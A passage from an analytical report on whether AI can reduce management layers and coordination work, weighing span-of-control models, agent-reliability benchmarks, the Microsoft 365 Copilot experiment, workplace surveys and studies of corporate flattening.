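With f at 0.05, this company needs at least three layers however much AI improves. Two layers would require a span of 64, so each direct report could take up no more than about 38 minutes of the manager's week.

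At a span of 17, the company would still lose most of its managers, going from 585 to about 260. At a span of 64, it would need only 65. Someone who accepts Farach's model can therefore agree with Dorsey and Botha that AI will make most middle managers unnecessary, and disagree only about whether it can replace the rest.

Farach's f covers choices that have serious consequences and can't easily be tested beforehand. A software team can often build two versions of a feature and keep the one that works better, so AI can turn that decision into routine testing. But a company with one senior post and two candidates can't appoint both and compare them. People may also keep making a decision themselves because somebody has to be accountable for it. In that case, f would stay above zero even if AI made the choice as well as a manager.

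For f to limit the span, these decisions have to increase with the number of direct reports. Decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal do, but those such as whether to open a factory don't. If a manager spends a quarter of the week on decisions that don't increase with the number of reports, the span with f at zero and gK at 7 falls from 64 to 48, but it can still grow without limit as AI improves. To test the model, researchers would have to find out whether managers still spend as much time on difficult decisions about each person after AI takes over the routine work.

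Nobody has measured this. Farach says he assumed f rather than estimating it, and his numerical examples illustrate the model without showing how real firms behave. The 0.05 used here is also only an example.

### Will better AI remove the remaining work?

Someone who shares Dorsey and Botha's expectations can reply that both models describe a temporary problem. As AI improves, it should make fewer mistakes for people to find and correct. It should also make better decisions, so f would fall towards zero.

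Fewer mistakes alone would not remove most of the checking. In the example where checking takes 0.4 units and correcting takes 0.8, reducing the error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the human time per task only from 0.48 to 0.41 units. Nearly all of the remaining time is spent checking. People have to check every output as long as they can't tell which ones are wrong, so checking limits the saving in much the same way as f limits the span.

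An AI system could reduce the checking by reliably flagging decisions that might be wrong. Suppose it handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 50 wrong. If its confidence scores are lowest for those 50, an employee can check the 200 lowest-scoring cases and leave the rest. If the scores are just as high for the wrong decisions as for the right ones, the employee has to check all 1,000 to be sure of finding the mistakes.

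In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the overall reliability of AI agents had improved only slightly over 24 months, although the models had become much better at completing tasks. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general office-assistant tasks, such as finding information and working with files, and 26 simulated requests to an airline's customer service. The agents tried each task five times, and the researchers also reworded the instructions and made some of the software tools fail.

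The improvement was uneven. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average stated confidence came closer to their actual accuracy. But an AI agent that gets 5 per cent of refund requests wrong could report 95 per cent confidence in every one, which would match its accuracy without helping anyone find the errors. Newer models got better at reporting lower confidence in their wrong answers on the airline tasks, but they hardly improved at this on the general tasks, where some of the newest did worse than older ones.

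This gives the reply some support in customer service, where requests and rules are fairly uniform, but less for a system that summarises everything a company's staff are doing, which is closer to the general tasks. The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample. Rabanser and colleagues add that unreliable AI can still be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output before it takes effect. When AI replaces that person, its mistakes take effect without review.

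Firms may also stop checking AI's work before it is safe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing makes automation cheaper, while checking becomes more expensive because few people can do it and some errors take a long time to appear. Firms then have a strong incentive to use the work unchecked. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that rarer errors can also make it more expensive to keep people alert. A company that stopped checking would report larger savings, but some mistakes would reach customers, who would have to notice them and get them corrected.

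*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can make the decisions in f. The researchers collected 502 points at which AI agents working on software or machine-learning research could have gone in two directions. They knew which direction had worked out better, either because separate attempts at the same task had gone different ways or because the agent had given up on one direction and succeeded with the other. They showed 14 models the work up to each point and asked them to choose. Each model made the choice twice, with the order of the options swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

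OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 59.7 per cent. The models averaged 62.3 per cent when the deciding evidence was already in the record, but only 21.0 per cent, no better than guessing, when it appeared only after substantial further work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

Training did help. Farach reports that Pan and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning of a second model, which had been told which choices succeeded. The trained model's accuracy on new software decisions rose by 17.9 percentage points. Advice drawn from earlier attempts also raised the share of 41 tasks that an AI agent completed, from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent. A company that kept good records of its past decisions might therefore be able to reduce f, as Dorsey and Botha would hope. But its records will seldom be as informative, because AI agents can attempt the same software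 task many times, whereas a company that promotes one candidate doesn't learn how the other would have done.

The results also don't show that managers would choose better, because Pan and colleagues don't report how often people picked the right direction before they knew the outcome. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, an experienced manager may be guessing too. A company would then keep the decision with a person for accountability, and more accurate AI would not change that.

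### The questions in dispute

The three positions lead to different predictions about several things that researchers can measure:

- **Time spent coordinating.** Dorsey and Botha's plan requires AI to save staff a lot of time on messages, meetings and reports. The saving has to remain large after subtracting the time they spend checking and redoing AI output, which some workplace studies have measured.
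- **Fewer managers.** If managers mostly relay information, an organisation with better information should work at least as well after removing layers. If Farach is right that each report brings decisions only a person can make, managers who take on too many reports will delay those decisions or make them badly.
- **Coordination among AI agents.** An employee who supervises several AI agents may have to monitor each of them and fit their work together. Farach raises this possibility, and it would mean that a company had replaced some of its old coordination costs with new ones.
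- **Decisions about people.** Hiring, pay and dismissal are among the clearest candidates for f. Human-resources departments that automate them can show whether people still have to make or review the important decisions, and how long that takes.
- **Customers' problems and time.** A chatbot reduces the total effort only if customers get their problems solved without spending more time than the company saves. The resolution rate bears on this directly, while the containment rate can rise because people give up.
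- **What companies do later.** If checking, corrections and unhappy customers cost more than a company expected, it should start to rehire staff. If it passes most of those costs to customers who can't leave, it may never need to.
- **Public services.** AI could help people find out what they qualify for and fill in the forms. It could also leave them to prove that an automated decision was wrong, and they usually have nowhere else to go.

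## Does AI cut the time spent on email, messages and meetings?

A large experiment in 2023 and 2024 found that an AI assistant saved office workers time on email but not in meetings. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email by one measure, and about half an hour less by another. Several later studies of newer tools describe busier workers, but they did not assign AI use at random, so it is harder to tell whether AI was the cause.

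### A randomised experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. It summarises email threads, drafts replies and answers questions about what people said in a meeting. The 66 large firms in the study recruited 7,137 employees, mostly early- or mid-career staff such as analysts and project managers. A randomly chosen half received a licence, and the researchers followed both groups for up to 24 weeks. A busy season or a reorganisation would affect both groups, so a difference between them is good evidence of Copilot's effect.

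Microsoft's programs logged when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents, but not what they wrote. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Before the experiment, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Being offered a Copilot licence reduced this by 1.3 hours. This is the intent-to-treat estimate, which averages the effect over everyone offered a licence, including those who did not use it. The average licence holder opened Copilot in 41 per cent of the weeks, and one in ten never opened it. Use varied between firms, from 6 per cent of weeks in one to 75 per cent in another.

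The 3.6 hours is the estimated saving for people who became regular users, meaning they used Copilot in at least half the weeks, because they had a licence. The researchers attributed the whole difference between the two randomised groups to the extra regular users in the group with licences. They didn't compare regular users with everyone else because keen users may have had different jobs or habits to begin with. Their estimates imply that the licences turned about 36 per cent of workers into regular users, and dividing the 1.3-hour difference between the groups by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours. The calculation assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they did save some, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

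The estimated time saved by Copilot users has changed with the definition of a user. Dillon and colleagues put it at 3 hours a week in an earlier version of the paper. A 2026 update, which counts 80 per cent of licence holders as users, puts it at about 2 hours, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The intent-to-treat estimate was 1.4 hours in both versions. It is the better guide for an employer deciding whether to buy licences for a whole department, since some staff won't use them.

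People with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, so they don't seem to have saved time by ignoring colleagues. They also spent 18 fewer minutes a week on email outside their normal hours.

### Why another paper found a saving of half an hour

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, analysed the experiment using data from 56 firms. They reported that people who used Copilot at least once a week spent 31 fewer minutes reading email, a much smaller saving. The two papers define a user differently, but their results differ mostly because they count different things as time spent on email.

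*Early Impacts* counts only the minutes when someone has an email open to read. *Shifting Work Patterns* counts whole sessions, which continue as long as the person opens another email within 15 minutes. Suppose someone reads emails at 9:00, 9:12 and 9:24, for a minute each, and works on a spreadsheet in between. That is three minutes of reading but a 25-minute session. If a summary from Copilot makes the 9:12 email unnecessary, reading time falls by one minute, but the session splits into two one-minute sessions, so session time falls by 23 minutes.

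| Hours or minutes per week | Average without Copilot | Effect of a licence | Effect for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sessions | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Reading emails | 2.8 hours | −12 minutes | −31 minutes |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 hours | +5 minutes, not significant | +11 minutes, not significant |

Session time includes writing replies, which reading time leaves out, so the true labour saving probably lies between the two. Both measures depend on people opening emails in Outlook, so they may miss time spent reading Copilot's summaries elsewhere.

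Regular users gained 3.6 hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without Outlook, which are better for difficult work than the same time in short pieces. But they were already spending some of that time on other work between emails, so an employer can't count all of it as labour saved.

In the firms that supplied job titles, managers without Copilot read 199 emails a week, compared with 131 for other staff. A Copilot licence led managers to open about ten fewer, but the change in their reading time was too small to distinguish from zero. This result doesn't support Dorsey and Botha's plan, but the sample was small, and many of the managers with licences may not have used them.

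### Habits that one person can change

People used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings, where it can transcribe a meeting, summarise it and list what people agreed to do. Yet Dillon and colleagues found no significant change in meeting time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect of a licence ran from one minute less a week to ten minutes more, which rules out all but a tiny saving. These figures cover only scheduled meetings in Teams, not those held in person.

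Dillon and colleagues attribute the contrast between email and meetings to who has to agree to a change. One person can decide to read summaries or check the inbox less often, but everyone who attends a weekly meeting has to agree to shorten or cancel it. Few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot, because each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time. For the median participant, 12 per cent of close co-workers had a licence. People can arrive late or leave early without others' agreement, and those with licences were very slightly more likely to do so.

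Another possibility is that Copilot made meetings more productive and teams responded by doing more in them. A team that needs half an hour less for its weekly updates may use the time to plan the next project. In that case, meeting time would stay the same even if everyone had Copilot. Dillon and colleagues prefer the first explanation because they found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended, but the logs don't record what people talked about.

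They also checked whether meetings changed more for people with more licensed colleagues, and found no significant difference. That is weak evidence against the first explanation, because even in the group with more licences, an average of only 37 per cent of close co-workers had one. To find out whether teams change their meetings together, researchers would have to give Copilot to some whole teams and not others.

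Some joint work did speed up. Documents with several contributors took 12 days to finish on average, and regular users finished theirs about three days sooner. This estimate measures elapsed time rather than hours worked, and it is imprecise because many participants rarely used Word. The result suggests that AI can reduce the time people wait for one another even where the number of meetings stays the same.

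The result fits Dorsey and Botha's view that assistants for individual employees don't remove coordination. The experiment did not test their alternative, the company world model.

### Developers who worked more on their own

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger change in how people worked together on open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. It followed 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024 and studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that is separate from the office product. GitHub, which hosts the projects, helped fund the study and gave the assistant free to people who maintained its most important projects.

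GitHub ranked projects by a secret formula and gave Copilot free to maintainers of projects inside a cutoff. Other maintainers usually had to pay $10 a month. Because nobody could work out how to get a project past the cutoff, projects just inside it should be much like those just outside. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore compared developers close to the cutoff, where free access was almost random.

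Free access raised the share of developers' activity devoted to coding by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44 per cent, and cut the share devoted to project management by 10 points, from about 40 per cent. Project management here includes sorting problem reports, assigning them to people and reviewing code that others have proposed. The effects were strongest in the first year. Developers with free access also worked in projects with 17 fewer other people than developers without it, who averaged 22.

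These effects look too large for the number of people who took up the offer. About 16 per cent of developers just inside the line ever used Copilot, against about 10 per cent just outside. If those extra six people in a hundred accounted for the whole 10-point fall in project management, each would have had to cut its share of their activity by more than 160 percentage points, which is impossible because a share can't fall by more than 100. Part of the difference must have another cause, such as chance or some remaining difference between the projects. Other statistical methods also pointed towards more coding and less project management, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

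If developers did interact less, there are two possible explanations. Copilot may have answered questions that they would otherwise have taken to colleagues, which would reduce the coordination needed. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with free access closed problem reports faster, which fits this explanation. But these developers also contributed to about 15 more projects that were new to them, and moved towards smaller projects. Someone who leaves a large project to start a small one has fewer people to deal with, but the large project still needs as much coordination as before. If a maintainer who used to review ten proposed changes a week now reviews five, another volunteer has to review the rest or the contributors have to wait.

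The data cover only public projects. About 46 per cent of Copilot use took place in weeks when the developer had no public activity, so some coordination may have moved to places the data don't cover.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), by contrast, looks at whole projects. Projects that used GitHub Copilot received more code, but coordinating the contributions took longer. The number of contributions accepted within ten days still rose by 5.1 per cent. A project can therefore spend more effort on coordination because AI helps it get more done, so coordination time alone is a misleading measure of whether AI helped.

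Two more recent studies of software teams also found that people kept working together. In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026), teams completed 59 per cent more work, measured in story points (their own estimates of how much a task involves), without writing significantly more lines of code. They spent less time writing code together and more time reviewing and integrating it, although this finding comes from observation and feedback sessions, not timed records. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found no significant link between a team's use of AI and how often its members coordinated. Teams that used more AI reported less fragmented communication, but this may be because well-run teams adopt AI sooner.

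### Email that doubled after people adopted AI

ActivTrak, a company whose software records what employees do on their computers, reports that time spent on email rose by 104 per cent after people started using AI, and time on chat and messaging by 145 per cent (*AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It*, 2026). The figures cover 10,584 people in 376 companies and compare the 180 days before each person adopted AI with the 180 days after. ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) adds that time did not fall in any of the categories the company measured.

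A comparison of this kind shows that something changed for these people around the time they adopted AI, but not how their email would have changed without it. Some may have turned to AI because they had just been promoted or taken on a large project, either of which would have brought more email anyway. If email among adopters rose from five hours a week to ten, while similar people who did not adopt AI went from five to nine over the same months, AI could explain at most one of the five extra hours.

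Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do. Those who use it may be more ambitious or have more work than colleagues in the same occupation. ActivTrak also reports that AI users' daily focus time fell by 9 per cent, while that of non-users hardly changed. Having a comparison group helps, but such differences between users and non-users could explain this result too.

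The increases are also hard to reconcile with the length of the working day. Every category grew by at least 27 per cent, which would have stretched an eight-hour day filled by these categories to more than ten hours. Yet across ActivTrak's larger dataset of 163,638 employees, the average working day shortened by nine minutes between 2023 and 2025. The categories may have made up only a small part of the day, or the 10,584 people may have been unusual. Either way, the doubling of email does not mean that AI doubled anyone's workload.

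*AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes a much stronger conclusion from ActivTrak's report: "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads." ActivTrak has a commercial reason to tell companies this. It sells data on how AI is changing work, and its announcement says most companies lack reliable data of that kind.

### Work passed on to colleagues

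An employee who writes faster with AI may give colleagues more to read, check and correct. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, use the term "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but doesn't help with the task. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. About 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and respondents judged that it made up 15.4 per cent of the work they received. In another account of the survey, which gives the sample as 1,004, BetterUp reports that 54 per cent of managers received workslop, compared with 38.5 per cent of other staff.

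The researchers' explanation, quoted by Gizmodo, is that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". Suppose a colleague saves an hour by having AI write a project summary, and three people then spend half an hour each working out what it means. The team has lost half an hour overall, but the colleague may report the summary as a success. In Xu and colleagues' model the firm arranges the checking, but here nobody has, so it falls to the recipients, who may not have been told that AI wrote the summary.

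Particle.news' *‘Workslop’ Emerges as a Key Drag on Workplace AI, New Research Finds* reports the survey's estimate that workslop takes up nearly two hours per incident and costs $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. But $186 a month for all 10,000 would be $22 million a year. The figures agree only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40 per cent of employees who receive workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $75 a month.

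These are people's own estimates, and they had to guess whether AI had written what they received. Colleagues also sent each other confusing reports before AI, so some of those hours are not new. A survey about bad AI output also leaves out good output, including summaries that saved readers time without their noticing AI had helped. Many people believe they are cleaning up after colleagues' use of AI, but the survey can't show whether offices lose time overall. BetterUp, too, sells its services as a solution to the problem it measured.

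The Microsoft experiment may have missed the effect of workslop, because its logs recorded how long people spent on email but not the quality of their messages. If Copilot users sent messages that took longer to understand, colleagues without licences would have done some of the extra reading. Where those colleagues were in the comparison group, that group's email time would have risen, and Copilot would have seemed to save more time than it did.

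### Doing more because AI makes it possible

AI can also leave people busier by making it easier to take on more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, described this in the Harvard Business Review in February 2026, before their research was finished. They studied a US technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. ITPro reports that the company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require their use. Ye regularly watched people work on site, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

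Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that work had intensified in three ways. Employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent instructions to AI during lunch or in the evening, so the day had fewer breaks. They also worked on several things at once, and some ran multiple AI agents while they sat in meetings or reviewed code. Many enjoyed this at the time, but looking back, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off.

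Taking on other people's tasks can reduce coordination. A designer who can write a small program with AI no longer has to ask an engineer for one, explain what is needed and wait. But if an engineer then has to check the program, a review replaces the request. Ye and Ranganathan's interviews are well suited to finding such changes, which logs of email and meetings would not show. The interviews don't measure how much time the company gained or lost, and a similar-sized company without AI might also have become busier over the same eight months.

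This account also seems to conflict with the Microsoft experiment, in which people with Copilot spent less time on email outside working hours. Both can be right, because an employee may spend less time on email in the evening and use that time to give instructions to an AI agent.

### Why the findings differ

The tools changed between these studies. The Microsoft experiment tested an early assistant that mainly summarised and drafted, and Hoffmann and colleagues studied a version of GitHub Copilot based on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. By 2025, the employees in the Berkeley study could leave AI agents working in the background. Better AI might save more time on each email, but it also makes new work easier to start, so the older experiments can't show which effect is larger now.

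The number of colleagues who have AI also matters. When only a few people have an assistant, they save time on roughly the same amount of email as before. Once everybody has one, people may send more messages because writing them takes less effort. If AI cuts the time each email takes by a quarter but people receive twice as many, their total time on email rises by half. The Microsoft experiment could not detect such an increase in messages because most colleagues had no licence. ActivTrak's figures would include it, since 80 per cent of the employees it monitored used AI at the time, but the effect can't be separated from everything else that changed.

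The studies also measured different things. Dillon and colleagues measured hours spent in particular programs, Hoffmann and colleagues measured shares of public activity, and BetterUp asked people for their impressions. None measured the total effort a group needed to complete the same work with and without AI.

The Microsoft experiment is by far the strongest evidence on whether AI cuts the time an individual spends on email, and it supports a modest saving. The surveys and fieldwork give good reason to doubt that the saving carries over to a whole office using newer tools, but they don't show that it disappears.

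### From saved hours to fewer managers

In all of these studies, AI assisted staff rather than replacing them, so managers were still there to settle disputes and answer questions. The time saved on email therefore doesn't show that a company could do without managers.

The saving would also be too small to remove a management layer. If Copilot saved 1.3 hours a week for a manager who spends all 40 hours on eight direct reports, that manager could manage 8.3 people. Saving the full 3.6 hours would raise that to 8.8. Doubling the span to 16, which removed one layer in the company of 4,096 workers, would require saving 20 hours a week.

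## Do organisations with fewer managers coordinate better?

Some companies now give each manager twice as many people as before, which an hour or two saved on email can't explain. Many were removing managers long before they had AI, often to save money. Researchers have found that US companies that invest more in AI tend to employ relatively fewer managers, although AI may be only part of the reason. There is much less evidence that companies coordinate better with fewer managers.

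### How much flatter companies have become

In surveys by the polling company Gallup, managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, according to HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026). That was up from 10.9 a year earlier and 50 per cent more than in 2013. But Gallup also found that the median has stayed at five or six, and that 13 per cent of managers have 25 or more reports. Growth in a few very large teams can raise the average substantially even if other teams stay the same size. For example, if nine managers have six reports each and one has 30, the average is 8.4. If the largest team grows to 60, the average rises to 11.4.

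Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* reports a larger change among 8,500 small businesses, where the payroll company Gusto found that the number of employees per manager rose from just over three in 2019 to nearly six. Many didn't replace managers who left. Restaurants and other service businesses did this first, because they needed to save money when wages rose after the pandemic. Owners who left posts empty before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 can't have been responding to it. Gusto's figures also cover only small firms, which have few layers of management to remove.

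Some large companies expect the trend to continue. In a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group, 38 per cent expected AI to leave them with fewer middle managers, and only 4 per cent expected fewer top executives. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) adds that the consulting firm Korn Ferry had reported the decline of middle management a year earlier and warned that companies could lose a "vital link" with employees. These are executives' predictions and a consultancy's warning, so they are weak evidence of how many managers companies have removed.

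In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) estimated the number of hierarchical layers in more than 3,100 US public companies. They inferred the layers from online résumés because companies rarely publish complete organisation charts. If many analysts in a company become team leads but few team leads become analysts, the method ranks team leads above analysts. If people move in both directions between two jobs, the method puts both jobs in the same layer.

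By this measure, the average number of layers fell between 2016 and 2023, but few companies became flatter. Only 18 per cent changed their number of layers, and three-quarters of the changes were increases. Much of the fall probably came from companies joining and leaving the stock market. For example, if five newly listed companies with four layers each join ten companies with ten layers each, the average drops from ten to eight even though no one has removed a manager.

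The measure tracks steps on a career ladder, not who reports to whom, so a company can double the number of people reporting to each manager without looking any flatter if its job titles and promotion paths stay the same. In a revised version covering 3,454 companies, Ewens and Giroud put the average at six layers, compared with about ten in the earlier version. The sample had grown only a little, so the difference probably comes from how they separated one layer from the next.

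Managers now supervise more people in some workplaces, especially small businesses and a minority of very large teams. The evidence that organisations are generally removing layers of management is weaker.

### Companies that hired AI specialists

*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) studies how US public companies changed between 2010 and 2018. It measures a company's investment in AI by the share of its employees with skills such as machine learning. It leaves out technology firms, which often produce AI tools as well as using them.

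A one standard deviation larger increase in a company's share of AI specialists, which is a typical difference between companies, was associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the share of junior employees. The shares of middle and senior managers each fell by about 0.8 points. In a company that stayed at 1,000 people, that would mean 16 more junior employees and about eight fewer managers at each of the two levels. "Junior" here includes anyone who doesn't manage others, so some may be experienced specialists.

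A company can lower its share of managers without removing any. If it has 200 middle managers among 1,000 employees and hires 42 junior people, the managers' share falls by 0.8 percentage points. Babina and colleagues had earlier found that companies investing in AI grew faster, so they checked whether growth explained the change in structure. The result stayed the same when they accounted for sales growth.

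Babina and colleagues also tried to rule out other causes. Adjusting for each company's size, finances, industry and location in 2010 barely changed the results. A company might still hire AI specialists and remove managers as part of the same reorganisation, so they isolated the investment that came from a greater supply of people with AI skills. The results still held, which makes AI a plausible cause.

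However, the same companies also hired more educated staff. The share of employees without a college education fell by about 7 points for the same increase in AI specialists. In Garicano's model, workers who know more take fewer problems to a manager. A company that can easily attract AI specialists can probably attract other graduates too, and those graduates may have needed less supervision with or without AI.

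Ewens and Giroud found a similar pattern between 2016 and 2023, using job adverts to measure investment in AI. Companies that sought more AI specialists ended up with fewer layers relative to other companies. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone would produce an estimate this large up to one time in ten. All four of their AI measures gave results in the same direction, but the measures overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. The estimate also depends on the few companies whose number of layers changed. Most of these companies added layers, so the result may partly reflect AI users adding fewer than others did.

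Most of this evidence comes from before companies had AI that could summarise a discussion or answer an employee's question, so it is a weak guide to how such AI affects management.

### Startups with fewer managers from the beginning

New companies can organise around current AI without first dismissing anyone. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups built around AI with other US startups from the same industry and period, mostly between 2020 and 2024. The AI startups had 25 per cent fewer employees, and the share of managers among their staff was about 15 per cent lower (for example, 17 in every 100 employees rather than 20). Their hierarchies were flatter by half a seniority level, yet investors valued the two groups about equally.

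The 25 per cent comes from nearly 2,900 startups that went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises young companies. According to Human Resources Director's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the difference was 12 per cent in a broader sample of startups with venture capital. Before adjustment, AI startups at Y Combinator had about 13 employees on average, compared with 42 at the other startups. Most of that gap therefore reflects differences in industry and founding date.

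Kim and Koning then asked why the AI startups were smaller. Companies that built AI into what they sell had about ten fewer employees than similar companies. Employees may also work faster with AI tools, and the AI startups' job adverts mentioned specific tools, such as the coding assistant Cursor, 2.6 times as often as other startups' adverts did. But companies that mentioned these tools more often were not smaller once Kim and Koning took other differences into account.

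This makes the startups poor evidence for Dorsey and Botha's plan, in which AI coordinates people. A company that sells lessons from an AI tutor doesn't have to employ tutors or anyone to schedule and supervise them. It has fewer managers because it has fewer employees, and AI may not have taken over any of a manager's tasks. Block would still have thousands of employees to coordinate.

The AI startups also employed a smaller share of entry-level staff and a larger share of senior staff. They resemble the firm that, in Xu and colleagues' model, automates workers' tasks and then hires fewer, more knowledgeable people. Kim and Koning caution that their findings are correlations. Founders who like small teams may be more likely to choose AI products. A structure that suits 13 people may also be hard to keep as a company grows, as Valve found.

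### Job adverts after ChatGPT

*Skill Deprioritization*, a paper in Management Science, examines whether established companies changed what they wanted from new staff after ChatGPT was released. The researchers counted job adverts from 1,820 US public companies in the 12 months before and after the release. They compared 966 companies in industries where language models can do more of the work with 854 in less exposed industries. They attribute only the extra change in the exposed industries to ChatGPT, because anything that affected both groups equally cancels out.

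The ranges in this table are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Skill in the adverts | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work into tasks | −23% | −32% to −12% |
| Coordination | −21% | −33% to −7% |
| Monitoring performance | −23% | −34% to −11% |
| Resolving conflicts | −20% | −38% to +3% |
| Designing incentives | −14% | −30% to +6% |
| Assigning people and resources to tasks | −9% | −23% to +7% |

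The researchers suggest that companies expect AI to take over much of the coordinating and monitoring, but still rely on people to resolve conflicts and assign work. That would support Farach's view that some decisions will stay with managers, but the figures are too imprecise to show that companies still rely on people to resolve conflicts. Job adverts asking for conflict resolution fell by an estimated 20 per cent, almost as much as those asking for coordination. Far fewer adverts mentioned conflict resolution, so the true change could be a large fall or none at all.

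The timing also calls for caution. In the exposed industries, adverts asking for coordination skills were already down 24 per cent in the first three months, and hardly any company can have reorganised around ChatGPT by February 2023. The researchers think companies were acting on what they expected AI to do, but a hiring slowdown that hit office-based industries harder could have had the same effect. The main results changed little when they left out technology and professional-services firms. The fall in demand for coordination skills also remained when they accounted for each company's total number of adverts, so a general slowdown is less likely to be the whole explanation.

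The exposed companies also advertised fewer management jobs relative to other jobs. If this continued, each manager would supervise more people. But adverts cover only new staff, and existing managers may have gone on coordinating as before.

Ordinary software can have a similar effect. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* reports that companies that adopted software for organising shared work went on to hire fewer managers per non-manager than companies without it. A company that modernises its systems may buy this software and AI in the same year, and a study of AI could then attribute to AI a change that the other software caused.

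### When companies removed layers before AI

Large US companies became flatter in the 1980s and 1990s. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 of them and found that the average number of managers reporting to the chief executive rose from 4.4 in 1986 to 7.2 in 1999. According to Knowledge at Wharton's description of their research, there were also fewer levels between the chief executive and the lowest managers responsible for a business's profits. Managers' pay also became more like that of partners who share in a firm's success.

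Consultants had promised, as Dorsey, Botha and Jassy do now, that flattening would push decisions down to people closer to the customer. In *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), Wulf concluded that flattened companies could instead end up with more control and decision-making at the top. For example, a chief executive who removes the chief operating officer starts to hear directly from the heads of seven businesses, and so knows more about each business and can more easily overrule the person running it.

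Decisions may still be faster in such a company, because they pass through fewer people. But the chief executive has to make more of them, and the heads of the businesses may have less freedom than before. Wulf's evidence concerns the top of large companies, so it doesn't show what happens when a company removes the managers of ordinary teams.

In 2002, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, got rid of the company's engineering managers because they wanted ideas to develop faster. The experiment lasted only a few months. David Garvin of Harvard Business School wrote in 2013 that too many employees went straight to Page about expense reports, conflicts with colleagues and other everyday problems. The managers' work still had to be done, and some of it had moved to Page, one of the busiest people at the company.

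AI could handle some of those problems for Page today. A program can check an expense report against the rules and approve it, but a conflict between two engineers is harder to hand over because they have to accept whoever settles it. Google's experience therefore supports removing managers only after the company has found a person or program to do each part of their job.

### What good managers and extra layers contribute

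Good managers keep people from leaving. In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (2021), Mitchell Hoffman and Steven Tadelis studied a large technology company whose employees rated their managers in surveys. They found that people with better-rated managers were less likely to leave. Those managers might simply have had happier teams, so Hoffman and Tadelis also looked at new employees and people who changed managers, and found the same link with turnover. However, better managers did not consistently improve most of the other outcomes in the company's records.

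In *The Value of Bosses* (2015), Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton followed workers at a big service company that recorded how much each of them got done. Replacing a boss from the worst tenth with one from the best tenth raised a team's output by more than adding a worker to a team of nine would.

Both studies compared good managers with bad ones, so neither shows what a team would do without any manager. A company might even gain by removing its worst managers and giving their teams to the best, but only if the best managers could still do what made them good with twice as many people. A manager who spends six hours a week coaching six people can give each of them an hour, but twelve people would get only half an hour each. Fortune (2026) argues that coaching and mentoring suffer first when teams grow this much, and that people early in their careers lose most.

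Comparisons between companies also give little reason to think flatter ones perform better. Ewens and Giroud compared companies of similar size in the same industry and year. Those with more layers of management had higher profits relative to their assets, and their share prices and business results fluctuated less. But they spent more on wages and overheads and earned less revenue per employee. They produced more patents, though not better ones.

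More layers may not have caused the higher profits, because a profitable company can afford more managers. Gusto's *The Manager Mass Exodus* reports that industries with more managers tend to have more productive workers. This is even weaker evidence that managers raise productivity, because industries also differ in their equipment, prices and training.

The best structure may also depend on a company's circumstances. In the revised version of their paper, Ewens and Giroud found that flatter companies coped better with the shock of COVID-19, perhaps because they could adapt faster. Drug companies, however, increased their layers by about 4 per cent after the pandemic began, when they had a difficult new problem to solve and expected much higher demand. In Garicano's model, a firm in that position adds experts for its workers to consult.

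### Block and Meta

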